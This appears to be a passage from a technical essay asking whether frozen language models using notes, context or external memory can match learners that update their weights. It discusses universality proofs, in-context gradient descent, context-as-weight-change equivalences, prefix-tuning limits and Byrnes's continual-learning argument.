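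Each state's prompt contains that state's rules. In ordinary English, the prompt for state A amounts to this: the result is "go to B, write 0, move right", but if the current symbol is 1, the result is "go to A, write 1, move right"; now give the result. An ordinary Python program around the model then repeats the following cycle:

1. It fetches the prompt stored under `op` and inserts the boot examples and the symbol under the head.
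2. It sends this text to the model, which returns a short string such as "go to B, write 0, move right" in a compact code.
3. It finds the instructions in that string by pattern matching, writes the symbol to the tape, adds or subtracts 1 from `i`, and puts the next state's prompt in `op`.
4. It stops if `op` says "halt", and otherwise begins again.

If the head starts at cell 42 in state A and the tape is blank (all zeros), the first four cycles go like this:

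| Cycle | State | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 42 | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| 2 | B | 43 | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| 3 | C | 44 | 0 | 0 | left | G |
| 4 | G | 43 | 1 | 1 | left | G |

In the fourth cycle, the head reads the 1 it wrote in the second. The model has no access to that earlier exchange, so it can get this information only from the memory.

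The Turing machine has 15 states and two symbols, which make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model set to choose the most probable token each time, and every output was correct. The rest of the proof is by induction. If the memory matches the Turing machine's tape, head position and state at the start of a cycle, and the model's output is correct, the memory still matches at the end of the cycle.

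The language model does only a small part of this work. The Python program stores the tape, tracks the position, fetches the symbol and decodes the result. Schuurmans limited the text processing to operations that a finite automaton can do, so that the universality wouldn't come from the parser alone. But the model's contribution is also finite. It chooses the correct one of two strings, and a 29-line table would do this just as well with far less computation.

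Universality therefore requires little more than a memory and a small, reliable set of rules, so we learn almost nothing about how capable a model is from knowing that it is universal.

Even so, the model barely succeeded, and Schuurmans describes its behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, the prompts had to be very compact, and he couldn't get reliable results from if-then-else statements. He couldn't simulate a universal machine with only six states without awkward workarounds, because each of its states needs three conditions. This should be much easier with newer models, as he expected.

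Someone would also have to translate the learner's entire training program and all its weights into zeros and ones on the tape of $U_{15,2}$. The billing assistant's knowledge of the ledger would then be somewhere in an enormous string of digits that no engineer could read.

### Universality from text alone

A year later Schuurmans himself objected that the parsers in the 2023 result did some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes both the parsers and the separate memory. The model reads a small window at the start of a long string, and the software adds the model's output to the end of the string. The window then moves forward by one symbol. Every symbol eventually comes round again, so the string works as a circular queue.

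This procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s that consists of rules of the form "if the string begins with these symbols, append those". The paper proves that a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols can simulate $U_{15,2}$. It also reports that, with a single system prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applies every rule correctly.

The paper acknowledges that this decoding is unusual. A language model learns to predict the token that comes right after its context, but this method appends the model's output to the end of a string it mostly can't see. Something outside the model also has to store that string, so the string could fairly be called an external memory with a very simple access rule.

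The simplicity is expensive. With $n$ symbols in the queue, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes $2n$ steps, but moving it one cell to the right involves a manoeuvre of

$$n(n-1)^2 + n + 1$$

steps. For a thousand symbols that is about 998 million calls to the model, all to move the head by one cell.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) address a slightly different question, whether one fixed network can do everything if only the prompt changes. They prove that a single Transformer of finite size, $\Gamma$, can compute any computable function $\varphi$ when given a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ specific to that function. The prompt for a function works for every input, however long.

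The prompt is a program in a small language with two tapes and instructions to move a head, write a 0 or 1, jump to another line depending on the current symbol, or halt. $\Gamma$ executes the program by writing a record of each step, and it reconstructs the state of the tapes from this record. The written steps are necessary because, under the usual theoretical assumptions, Transformers that answer immediately can't determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. If a function takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine, $\Gamma$ needs at most on the order of $t \log t$ written steps.

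This is much more efficient than the circular queue, and it brings the argument closer to ordinary use, where the program arrives as text. But Qiu and colleagues designed $\Gamma$ to be an interpreter rather than training it. They also assume exact arithmetic, with precision that grows as the computation gets longer, and a context that can hold the entire record. Their theorem therefore shows what some Transformer can do, but a company's trained model may not be able to do the same.

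### A gradient step in a notebook

A capable language model doesn't need a Turing machine to simulate a learner. It can do the arithmetic in a notebook. Suppose the notebook contains these lines:

- The model is $y = wx$, and $w$ is now 0.
- For each example, find the error $wx - y$, multiply it by $x$, and subtract 0.1 times the result from $w$.
- Write down the new $w$.

The second line is gradient descent for a loss of half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, with a learning rate of 0.1.

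The first example is (2, 6). With $w = 0$ the prediction is 0 and the error is −6, so the gradient is −12 and the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. The frozen model writes 1.2 in the notebook and the session ends. The next session's example is (1, 3). The prediction is now 1.2, the error and the gradient are both −1.8, and the weight becomes 1.2 + 0.18 = 1.38. If a user later asks for the prediction for an input of 10, the model reads the notebook and replies 13.8.

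A program that stored $w$ as a real weight would also reply 13.8. The two systems give the same answers after every example, even to questions neither has seen, and both get closer to the correct rule of tripling the number as more examples arrive. If the notebook also allowed the model to change the 0.1, the model would be simulating a self-modifying learner.

Simulating a learner with a billion weights is impractical. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, or six billion operations per token for this learner. Suppose the frozen model writes ten tokens to simulate each operation, at 100 tokens a second. It would need 60 billion tokens and about 19 years to simulate learning from a single token of text. Using what was learned would then take roughly another six years for each token of the answer. Many copies could share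 the work, but they wouldn't reduce the total computation. If the frozen model has 100 billion weights and uses two operations per weight for each token it writes, it performs about two trillion operations to simulate one of the learner's.

Storage is also a problem, though a smaller one. At five tokens per number, a billion weights take up five billion tokens, enough to fill 2,500 context windows of two million tokens each, so the model would have to read them in pieces.

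Cook and Reckhow's theorem is about how running times grow, so a factor of two trillion correctly counts as a constant. A slowdown that large would still matter to an employer who needed the work done. The simulation meets the grades of equivalence that require the same outputs and the same generalisation, mistakes included, but it completely fails the one that requires the same learning curve for the same amount of computation.

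### Errors and understanding

The proofs assume that every step is correct. If the notebook arithmetic went wrong once in a million operations, the update from one token of text would contain about 6,000 errors.

Some errors would do little harm. If the model miscopies the first result as 2.1 instead of 1.2, the example (1, 3) then brings the weight to 2.19 instead of 1.38. The error has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.81, and it shrinks by another tenth with each further example of this kind, because gradient descent corrects a wrong weight in the same way as an untrained one. But if the model miscopies "subtract" in the instruction as "add", the same example pushes the weight further from 3 every time, and more examples can't correct the mistake. The notebook contains both the weights and the learning rule, and the rule needs much more protection than the weights.

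Schuurmans's construction keeps errors from accumulating because the model only ever receives 29 different prompts and returns the same output each time it receives a given one. Checking each prompt once is therefore enough for a computation of any length, assuming that the hardware and software are deterministic. Notebook arithmetic, by contrast, keeps producing prompts that nobody has checked. One could split it into single-digit operations and check all of those, but this would multiply an already enormous amount of computation.

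In Schuurmans's set-up, the frozen model doesn't need to understand what it is simulating. It would receive the same 29 prompts whether the tape encoded a program learning French or one learning chess. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about computers with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces sensible Chinese replies. A standard answer to Searle is that the man is only a component and that the whole system understands. One can say the same about the simulated learner, but on that view the frozen model is still only a component, and it can use what the learner has learned only by reading the learner's outputs.

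The simulation is also a strange way to use a language model, because the frozen model's knowledge of programming, money and English only helps it follow the instructions. The simulated learner starts with $w = 0$ and has no prior knowledge. The ledger note, by contrast, relies on what the model already knows about ledgers and code. A proof that the model could simulate a learner that starts from scratch is therefore not evidence that short notes will be enough.

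The argument does refute some strong claims. If a learner running on a computer can acquire a skill, then the claim that a system with frozen weights can't possibly acquire it is false as a statement about computability. This applies even to Patel's queue of saxophone students if we take "no text" literally. A text could contain the weights of a trained controller for a robot's lips and fingers, and a reader able to execute it would play well on the first try. Patel obviously has a different kind of reader in mind. The rest of his claim is about readers and notes that could feasibly exist, and universality has no bearing on that. Byrnes regards this kind of equivalence as trivial.

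### The model that trains another model

The simulation takes far less work if the frozen model can use a computer. The model can write a training script in a few hundred tokens and run it, and the processor then performs the six billion operations in well under a second. Language models already write code of this kind, so no elaborate proof is needed to show that this is possible.

Suppose the billing assistant has access to 20,000 old invoices, some of which customers disputed. It writes a script that trains a small neural network to predict disputes, saves the network's weights to a file, and leaves a note to run the network on new invoices before sending them. On Thursday, a new session reads the note, runs the network and catches a faulty invoice that no part of the system could have caught on Monday, before the assistant trained the network.

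The assistant learned to spot bad invoices while the language model's weights stayed the same. The whole system, which includes the model, the note and the saved network, changed its state and improved, but it did so partly because gradient descent changed the saved network's weights. The example shows that the language model's weights don't have to change, but it doesn't support the claim that a system can learn without any weight updates. Anyone who counts it as a success for external memory should say which of these claims they are defending.

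Where the skill is stored also affects what the system can do with it. The small network takes an invoice and returns a probability. The language model can use this number, but it can't explain the number or apply the underlying pattern when designing a new invoice format unless it studies the network and writes down what it finds. This arrangement works well for skills with a clear input and output. It works less well for the engineer's six months of scattered knowledge about the billing software, because that knowledge affects nearly every line of code she writes.

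If the company has access to the weights, the assistant could go further and fine-tune a copy of itself on its notes, then hand its work to the copy. Neither model's weights change while it is in use, but the system that serves the company answers with different weights on Tuesday than on Monday because of what happened on Monday. If we classify the system by its state and its update rule, it is a weight-updating learner whose update rule includes a language model writing a script.

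## When text in the context acts as a change of weights

A frozen model that simulates a learner in a notebook is slow because it writes out every multiplication as text. A more direct argument that memory and weights can do the same job starts from algebra. A layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same outputs as a layer that keeps its original weights and uses a record of its training. Several researchers have tried to extend this result to language models, to show that reading a note amounts to a small change of weights.

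### A trained layer written as a memory

A linear layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$ and outputs $Wx$. Most of the weights in a language model belong to layers of this kind. In training step $t$ the layer receives an input $x_t$ and an error signal $e_t$, which gives the size and direction of the correction to each output. (For a loss of half the squared error, the signal is the learning rate times the difference between the target and the layer's answer.) Gradient descent adds the product of the two to the weights. After $T$ steps, starting from $W_0$, the weights are

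$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\, x_t^\top$$

and the layer's output for a new input $x$ is

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

The dot product $x_t \cdot x$ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, so it can measure similarity. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, interpret the last sum as attention over a memory. The training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values, and the new input is compared with every key. They note that the mathematics dates from the 1960s, and that their contribution was to apply it to deep networks and examine which training examples a given answer depends on.

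Suppose a linear layer has two inputs, one output and weights of zero. It trains on the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), with error signals 2 and 1. Gradient descent adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (1, 1) to the weights, which become (3, 1). For the query (1, 2), the layer then outputs 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The memory method leaves the weights at zero and stores the inputs and error signals instead. It multiplies each error signal by the dot product of the query and the stored input. The dot products are 1 and 3, so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The two methods agree for every query, and for every linear layer in any network that learns by gradient descent.

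Each error signal, though, has to be computed from the weights left by the previous updates. Suppose the targets were 2 and 3 and the learning rate was 1. The untrained layer outputs 0 for the first input, so the first signal is 2 and the weights become (2, 0). It then outputs 2 for the second input, so the second signal is 3 − 2 = 1. A system that stored both examples and computed both signals from the initial weights would get 2 and 3, and would output 11 for the query. If the examples arrived in the opposite order, the signals would be 3 and −1 and the output would be 8. (The rule that fits both examples exactly gives 4.) The identity shows that the results of learning can be stored in a list instead of a table of weights, but filling that list still requires running the training one step after another.

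The sentence about tenths of a cent in the billing assistant's file is neither a layer's input nor an error signal, so the algebra does not imply that retrieving it will have the same effect as training on it.

The list also gets very long. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each training token adds 8,192 numbers to the list. The layer has about 16.8 million weights, so the list is larger than the layer after 2,048 tokens. After a trillion tokens, it is nearly 500 million times larger. Irie and colleagues used only small image classifiers and small language models for this reason.

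In the example, the layer correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 0) after its first step, but answers 3 after the second. If we describe the layer by its weights, the second update has damaged what it learned from the first. But we can also describe it as a memory that still holds the first example in full. The error then comes from retrieval, because the second example is similar enough to the query to add 1 to the answer. Irie and colleagues conclude that such a memory never forgets anything, but that keeping everything doesn't make a system better than one of fixed size if its retrieval is too weak to use what it keeps. An external memory that retrieves by crude similarity can have the same interference between examples as a layer's weights.

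### Attention layers that take gradient steps

The dual form expresses a trained layer as something like attention. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) asked the reverse question, whether attention over examples in the context could do what training does.

Normal attention applies the softmax function to its similarities, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. The construction leaves softmax out, which gives linear attention. Each token in the context holds one example, an input $x_j$ and its target $y_j$, and a last token holds the new input. With suitable weights, the keys and queries copy the inputs, the values compute the errors of a starting rule on the examples, and a final matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/N$, the learning rate divided by the number of examples. The layer then changes the last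 token by exactly the amount that one gradient step on the squared error would change the prediction.

With the two examples from above and a learning rate of 1, the layer starts from zero and predicts ½ × (2 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 5.5 for the query (1, 2). A second layer of the same kind takes another step and predicts 3.75. The third predicts 4.25 and the fourth about 4.06, so the predictions approach 4. The network takes one step per layer, and its own weights never change, because the rule being improved exists only in the numbers passing through the layers.

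This shows that an attention layer could take gradient steps, but a trained one might do something else. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction after they corrected for arbitrary rescalings. Deeper networks learned to do somewhat better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues expected the finding to explain only a limited part of what happens in full language models.

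Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, think even this is too generous. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the claim that the weights of ordinary pretrained models do. The evidence at the time mostly supported the first claim, because it came from hand-designed weights or from networks trained only on the task in question. Language models instead train on ordinary text and develop in-context learning as a by-product.

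They also checked whether real models' weights resemble the designed ones. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model the size of Meta's open model LLaMA-7B. The actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The factor $\eta/N$ also poses a problem because it depends on the number of examples, so a model with fixed weights would somehow have to adjust it for each prompt.

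Their other argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the errors, so order makes no difference, but language models can give different answers when the same examples are reordered. By itself, this rules out only the batch version, because training on one example at a time also depends on order, as the answers 5 and 8 above show. Shen and colleagues also tested one-at-a-time training and found that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B was still considerably more sensitive to order.

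They then taught LLaMA-7B four text classification tasks from up to eight examples, once in the prompt and once by fine-tuning, and compared each version's ten most likely tokens. These tokens matched less closely between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. Prompting was also more accurate in most cases. Fine-tuning on eight examples classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to prompting with a few.

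Shen and colleagues' results are decent evidence against the claim that a pretrained model reading examples does the same thing as fine-tuning on them, though they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis. They tested LLaMA-7B, which is weak by current standards. They also could not search for the hidden rule that a model might be training internally, and fine-tuned only a few plausible parts of the network. The difference favours memory when examples are scarce, as they normally are for the billing assistant.

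### Rewriting the context as a weight change

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found an equivalence between text in the context and a change of weights. It does not require special weights, a regression problem or examples. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Text in the context can affect the feed-forward network only by changing the input it receives from the attention layer.

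Suppose the feed-forward network multiplies its input by 3. Its input from attention is 4 without the ledger note and 5 with it, so the note raises the output from 12 to 15. Changing the weight from 3 to 3.75 would produce the same output without the note, since 3.75 × 4 = 15.

For whole lists of numbers, let $a$ be the output of attention for the current token without the extra text, and $a + \delta$ its output with the text. The first weight matrix of the feed-forward network is $W$. The change

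$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

gives $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$, because $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$. The block with changed weights and no text now computes exactly what the original block computes with the text. $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning that each of its rows is a multiple of the single list $a^\top$, and it is the smallest change of $W$ that works.

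The formula requires only that $a$ isn't zero. It works for any kind of attention layer, with or without softmax, and even for a recurrent network in place of attention. If the block also adds its input to its output, as most do, a second small change to an additive term accounts for this. Making changes in every layer extends the result to a whole network. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs at each layer agreed to about one part in a million.

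*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Qwen and other open models, which lack the additive term or arrange their layers differently. The researchers tested it on Google's Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model with changed weights and no prompt always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. In the commonly used 16-bit format, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

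So context is exactly equivalent to a weight change for nearly every current language model. But this equivalence is weaker than it sounds, because $\Delta W$ depends on $a$ and $\delta$, which are different for every token. Suppose that for the next token attention outputs 2 without the note and 6 with it. The right result is 3 × 6 = 18. The weight of 3.75 that worked for the previous token gives 7.5, and getting 18 would now take a weight of 9. Nor can anyone obtain the weight change without having the model read the text. Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed all the changes for each token of the forecast, and to do so they first ran the original model on the full text to find out what each layer should produce.

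This is also why the change disappears when the text is removed from the context. Without the text, $\delta$ is zero and so is $\Delta W$. Dherin and colleagues are clear that the computer never carries out the update. The update is another way to describe a calculation that uses the original weights throughout, so only the note in external memory persists.

Dherin and colleagues also show that as the model takes in one token after another, the matching sequence of weight changes has the form of gradient descent. This form alone doesn't show that the model learns as it would in fine-tuning. As they note, any sequence of changes has it for a suitable loss, one that is linear in the weights with a slope chosen to produce each change. They rely instead on an experiment with small networks trained on regression, in which the implied changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning.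 The experiment doesn't resolve the doubts of Shen and colleagues, which concern models trained on natural text.

### Making the change last

A weight change that permanently absorbed a text would consolidate it without the usual training. In linear attention, the context contributes to the attention output through a fixed matrix, the sum of each value times its key, which is applied to the current query. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) finds no general way to put that matrix into the model's existing weights, but the conversion becomes exact if engineers add extra bias terms to hold it. With softmax attention, the contribution is no longer a fixed matrix applied to the query, and Dherin and colleagues take this to suggest that no single weight change can represent the context exactly for all queries.

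An approximate weight change may be good enough. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B with and without an instruction on a set of sample inputs, then fitted one lasting weight change as close as possible to all the temporary ones. They compared the changed model without the instruction to the original model with it.

| Task | Original model with the text | Changed model without it |
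|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary of 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| Invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

Ten sample inputs were enough for the arithmetic. The result for capitals is strange, because the capitals were presumably already stored in the model's weights, and the change only had to make the model answer with one. The dictionaries are the closest case to storing new facts, and the losses grow with the number of entries. Mazzawi and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped considerably when the questions were worded differently from the samples used to fit the change. With the dictionary in its context, the model can respond to whatever question comes next, because it computes a new response each time. A lasting change has to work for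 questions that come after it is made, and this one was partly fitted to the wording of the samples. The method also processes its samples in batches, with a learning rate and a penalty against overfitting, so it is rather similar to ordinary training.

### What a prefix can and cannot do

The equivalence so far concerns a text that the model has already read, and doesn't establish how much any text could change. Most of the formal work on this question studies prefixes, which are vectors that engineers place in front of the input in every layer and adjust by training. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the technique, ranks ordinary words as the least expressive option, trained vectors at the input layer as more expressive, and prefixes in all layers as the most expressive. So if no prefix of a given length can achieve something, no written note of that length at the start of the context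 can either. But a prefix may achieve something that no such note can, because its vectors need not correspond to any words.

Petrov and colleagues (2023) identified a limit that follows from how softmax works. Suppose that while reading an invoice, an attention layer gives 80% of its attention to the net amount and 20% to the tax. Someone adds a prefix that attracts half of all the attention. The layer now gives 40% to the net amount, 10% to the tax and 50% to the prefix. The net amount still gets four times as much as the tax. In general the new output is

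$$\alpha\, v_{\text{prefix}} + (1-\alpha)\, o$$

where $o$ is the old output, $v_{\text{prefix}}$ is what the prefix contributes and $\alpha$ is its share of the attention. The prefix can dilute the old output and push it in some direction, but it can't make this layer compare the parts of the invoice differently. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the keys and queries.

How much this matters in a deep network is disputed. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that, in experiments, prefixes substantially altered the attention patterns of language models, and longer prefixes altered them more. It concludes that a fixed attention pattern isn't the reason prefix-tuning performs poorly. The two findings are largely compatible, because a prefix takes attention away from everything else and, from the second layer onwards, also changes the vectors that each layer compares. The 4 : 1 ratio is therefore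 guaranteed to hold only in the first layer.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a one-layer network and under mild assumptions about its frozen weights, there is a dataset of two examples that prompt tuning cannot learn. The two examples share a token, and the prompt can't remove the dependence between the outputs for that token.

In 2024, however, Petrov and colleagues proved that a single frozen attention head can approximate any continuous function if it has the right prefix, according to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025). For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

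Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show in a particularly transparent way how this kind of result works. Their prompt makes the frozen layer behave like a kernel smoother, a statistical method from the 1960s. A kernel smoother stores examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and answers a query $x$ with a weighted average of the stored $y_i$, giving more weight to examples near the query:

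$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

The number $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Softmax attention is also a weighted average of stored values, with weights proportional to $e^{q \cdot k_i}$ for a query $q$ and keys $k_i$. Suitable keys make the two formulas the same, because $\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot x_i + \lVert x_i\rVert^2$ and the term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancels from the fraction. Attention then interpolates between the examples in the prefix.

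A table of this kind is reliable only near the inputs it stores. If the prefix holds the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), its answer to 10 is an average of 2, 4 and 6, so it can't exceed 6. To get 20, the prefix needs an entry near 10. Spacing entries one tenth of the range apart takes about ten entries if the input is a single number, a hundred if it is a pair, and ten billion if it is a list of ten numbers. Hsu and Lai's bounds are lower when the inputs that occur vary in only a few independent ways, and they also allow a shorter prompt if its vectors contain larger numbers or the network is wider. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of tokens needed by building a special function into the first layer of an eight-layer transformer, which moves some of the computation from the prompt to the network.

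The frozen network in Hsu and Lai's theorem has random, untrained weights. Universal approximation therefore isn't what makes notes useful, because if it were, an untrained model would serve the billing company as well as a trained one. A short note depends on what the model reading it already knows, and neither the theorem nor the simulated learner that starts from scratch accounts for that knowledge.

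### Tasks that no evidence points to

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, take the reader's training into account. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor. In training it met many tasks, and in use it works out from the context which of them it is probably facing, then averages their predictions:

$$p(x_{\text{next}} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \text{context})\; p(x_{\text{next}} \mid \tau, \text{context})$$

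Here $\tau$ stands for a task. A prompt is evidence, so it can change the probability of each task in the sum, but it can't add new tasks.

The test case is coin flips. Suppose a network has trained on coins of every possible bias, all equally common. If the new task is a coin that comes up heads 20% of the time, a long prompt in which one flip in five is heads makes the network predict almost correctly, and in the experiments a prefix reached the target. Now suppose the new task is a coin drawn from a bag, where half the coins have a 20% chance of heads and half have an 80% chance. The ideal predictor starts by giving heads a 50% chance, becomes confident about which kind of coin it has after very few flips, and never gives heads more than an 80% chance. For comparison, the table shows the predictions of an ideal network trained on coins of every bias, first without a prompt and then with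 a prompt of five heads and five tails.

| Flips so far | Ideal for the bag | No prompt | Prompt of 5 heads, 5 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 head | 68% | 67% | 54% |
| 2 heads | 76% | 75% | 57% |
| 10 heads | 80% | 92% | 73% |
| 100 heads | 80% | 99% | 95% |

No sequence of flips fixes this, because none can indicate that only two biases are possible. A longer prompt makes the network slower to respond to the first few flips, and a shorter one makes it overshoot sooner. Genewein and colleagues found that prefixes failed on the bag while some methods of changing the weights succeeded.

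The implications for a language model are less clear. If told that every coin in the bag is either a 20% or an 80% coin, a good model could calculate the right odds, because its training included descriptions of rules and not only flips. The bound applies to tasks that the model could not assemble from anything in its training, and we can't tell from the theory which tasks those are for a model trained on much of the internet. The ledger's tenths of a cent are clearly not among them. People disagree about whether an unfamiliar field of mathematics would be.

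### How many steps fit in one pass

Even if the context contains all the right information, the number of layers limits the serial depth of a forward pass. In a model with 100 layers, no chain of dependent steps in a forward pass can be longer than 100 layers, however long the context is. Adding notes only gives the model more to work on at once.

Tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps means updating its position once per swap. Theorists believe but haven't proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for lists of every length if it must answer immediately. A model can avoid this limit by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each token it writes enters the bottom layer of the next pass, so a 100-layer model that writes a thousand tokens can run a chain of up to 100,000 layers.

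*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this helps depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length $n$ of the input. If it grows only like the logarithm of $n$, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to $n$, then with a small change to the usual design the model can do anything a finite automaton can, including the cups. If it may grow like any fixed power of $n$, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. These results, like the proofs that a model with memory is a universal machine, are about what suitable weights could do.

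A single pass can sometimes do more than it appears to. The model can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that a thousand swaps take about ten rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of $n$ is enough for every such problem. A 100-layer model could in principle follow a very long list without writing anything. Other calculations have no known shortcut, and the model must write out the steps for those.

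Gradient descent is a long chain of steps too, because each error signal depends on the weights that the previous step produced. After 10,000 updates, a learner's weights contain the result of 10,000 consecutive steps, and the learner can use that result in one pass. A frozen model reading the same examples for the first time can take only as many consecutive steps as its layers allow. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, four layers take four gradient steps. Dherin and colleagues describe an implied weight update for every token in the context, but these updates don't add consecutive steps. Each represents the combined effect of the tokens so far on the original weights, and the model computes that effect within its usual number of layers.

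(Some learning problems do have shortcuts. Nobody needs 10,000 gradient steps to fit a straight line, since a formula gives the answer directly.)

A memory system can make up the difference if it writes down intermediate results and saves the ones later sessions will need. In the first example of this section, the model could write that the first signal is 2, which makes the weights (2, 0), and that the second signal is 1, which makes them (3, 1). If it saves "weights (3, 1)", a later session can answer the query (1, 2) with two multiplications and an addition, whereas if it saves only the two training examples, every later session has to work out the weights again first.

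## The objection that new concepts have to be learned in the weights

The note "weights (3, 1)" saves a later session some work because the model's training already covered what weights are and how to multiply by them. A note about an idea that wasn't in its training may be much less useful. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a frozen model can't keep improving the way a real learner does. In the discussion that followed, Byrnes added that a frozen model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights. If he is right, better notes and longer contexts will help a frozen model with the ledger but will never enable it to learn a new science.

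### Learning as AlphaZero does it

Byrnes is strict about what counts as continual learning. His central examples are the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games; AlphaZero, a program that plays board games; and the human brain over a lifetime. Each has a rule for choosing its next action and at least one rule for permanently changing its weights so that it does better later.

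These learners can start from random weights and reach expert level because they build on what they have already learned. They also discover things that nobody shows them. For example, an Atari player improves without an expert to copy, and humans invented language and mathematics. He calls what they gain knowledge, meaning new ways of understanding a situation, and distinguishes it from information about what is going on in the situation, such as the ledger note.

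He says that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a 35-year-old expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He also imagines sealing off a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Amodei's phrase for a large population of very capable AIs) for the equivalent of a hundred years. He thinks real geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he doesn't believe that language models with long contexts would.

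The billing assistant could do its job well without meeting this standard. One commenter asked whether an agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database is learning continually. Byrnes replied that this was definitely not what he meant by "real" continual learning and that he had no opinion on what else to call it.

### The frozen imitator of a game-player

Suppose a deep Q network learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million training iterations. A transformer trains on the record by predicting each next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by choosing the moves it predicts. Byrnes asks whether it will keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it plays far better than its teacher ever did in the record. He thinks it won't, even with all ten million moves in its context. His argument goes roughly like this:

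1. The teacher gets better because its weights change, so an imitator that improves in the same way must reproduce the effects of those changes.
2. The imitator's weights are frozen, so it has to do this with the temporary numbers it computes while running.
3. No feasible transformer can reproduce millions of updates of a different learning algorithm in this way, even with 10,000 forward passes of written reasoning.
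4. The imitator therefore stops improving at about the level it has seen.

He accepts that an ideal imitator would succeed. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method based on all computable hypotheses, would identify and run the teacher's learning algorithm, but no possible computer could perform this induction. Training a transformer only finds the transformer that comes closest to the teacher. He also accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. But he thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of updates produce is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself.

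The third premise is the disputed one. Even if it is true, the argument is only about copying a particular learner. A system that improved at Breakout by its own method, such as writing down which shots work, could satisfy an employer without reproducing any of the teacher's updates. Ruling out such a system requires the separate claim that new concepts have to be learned in the weights.

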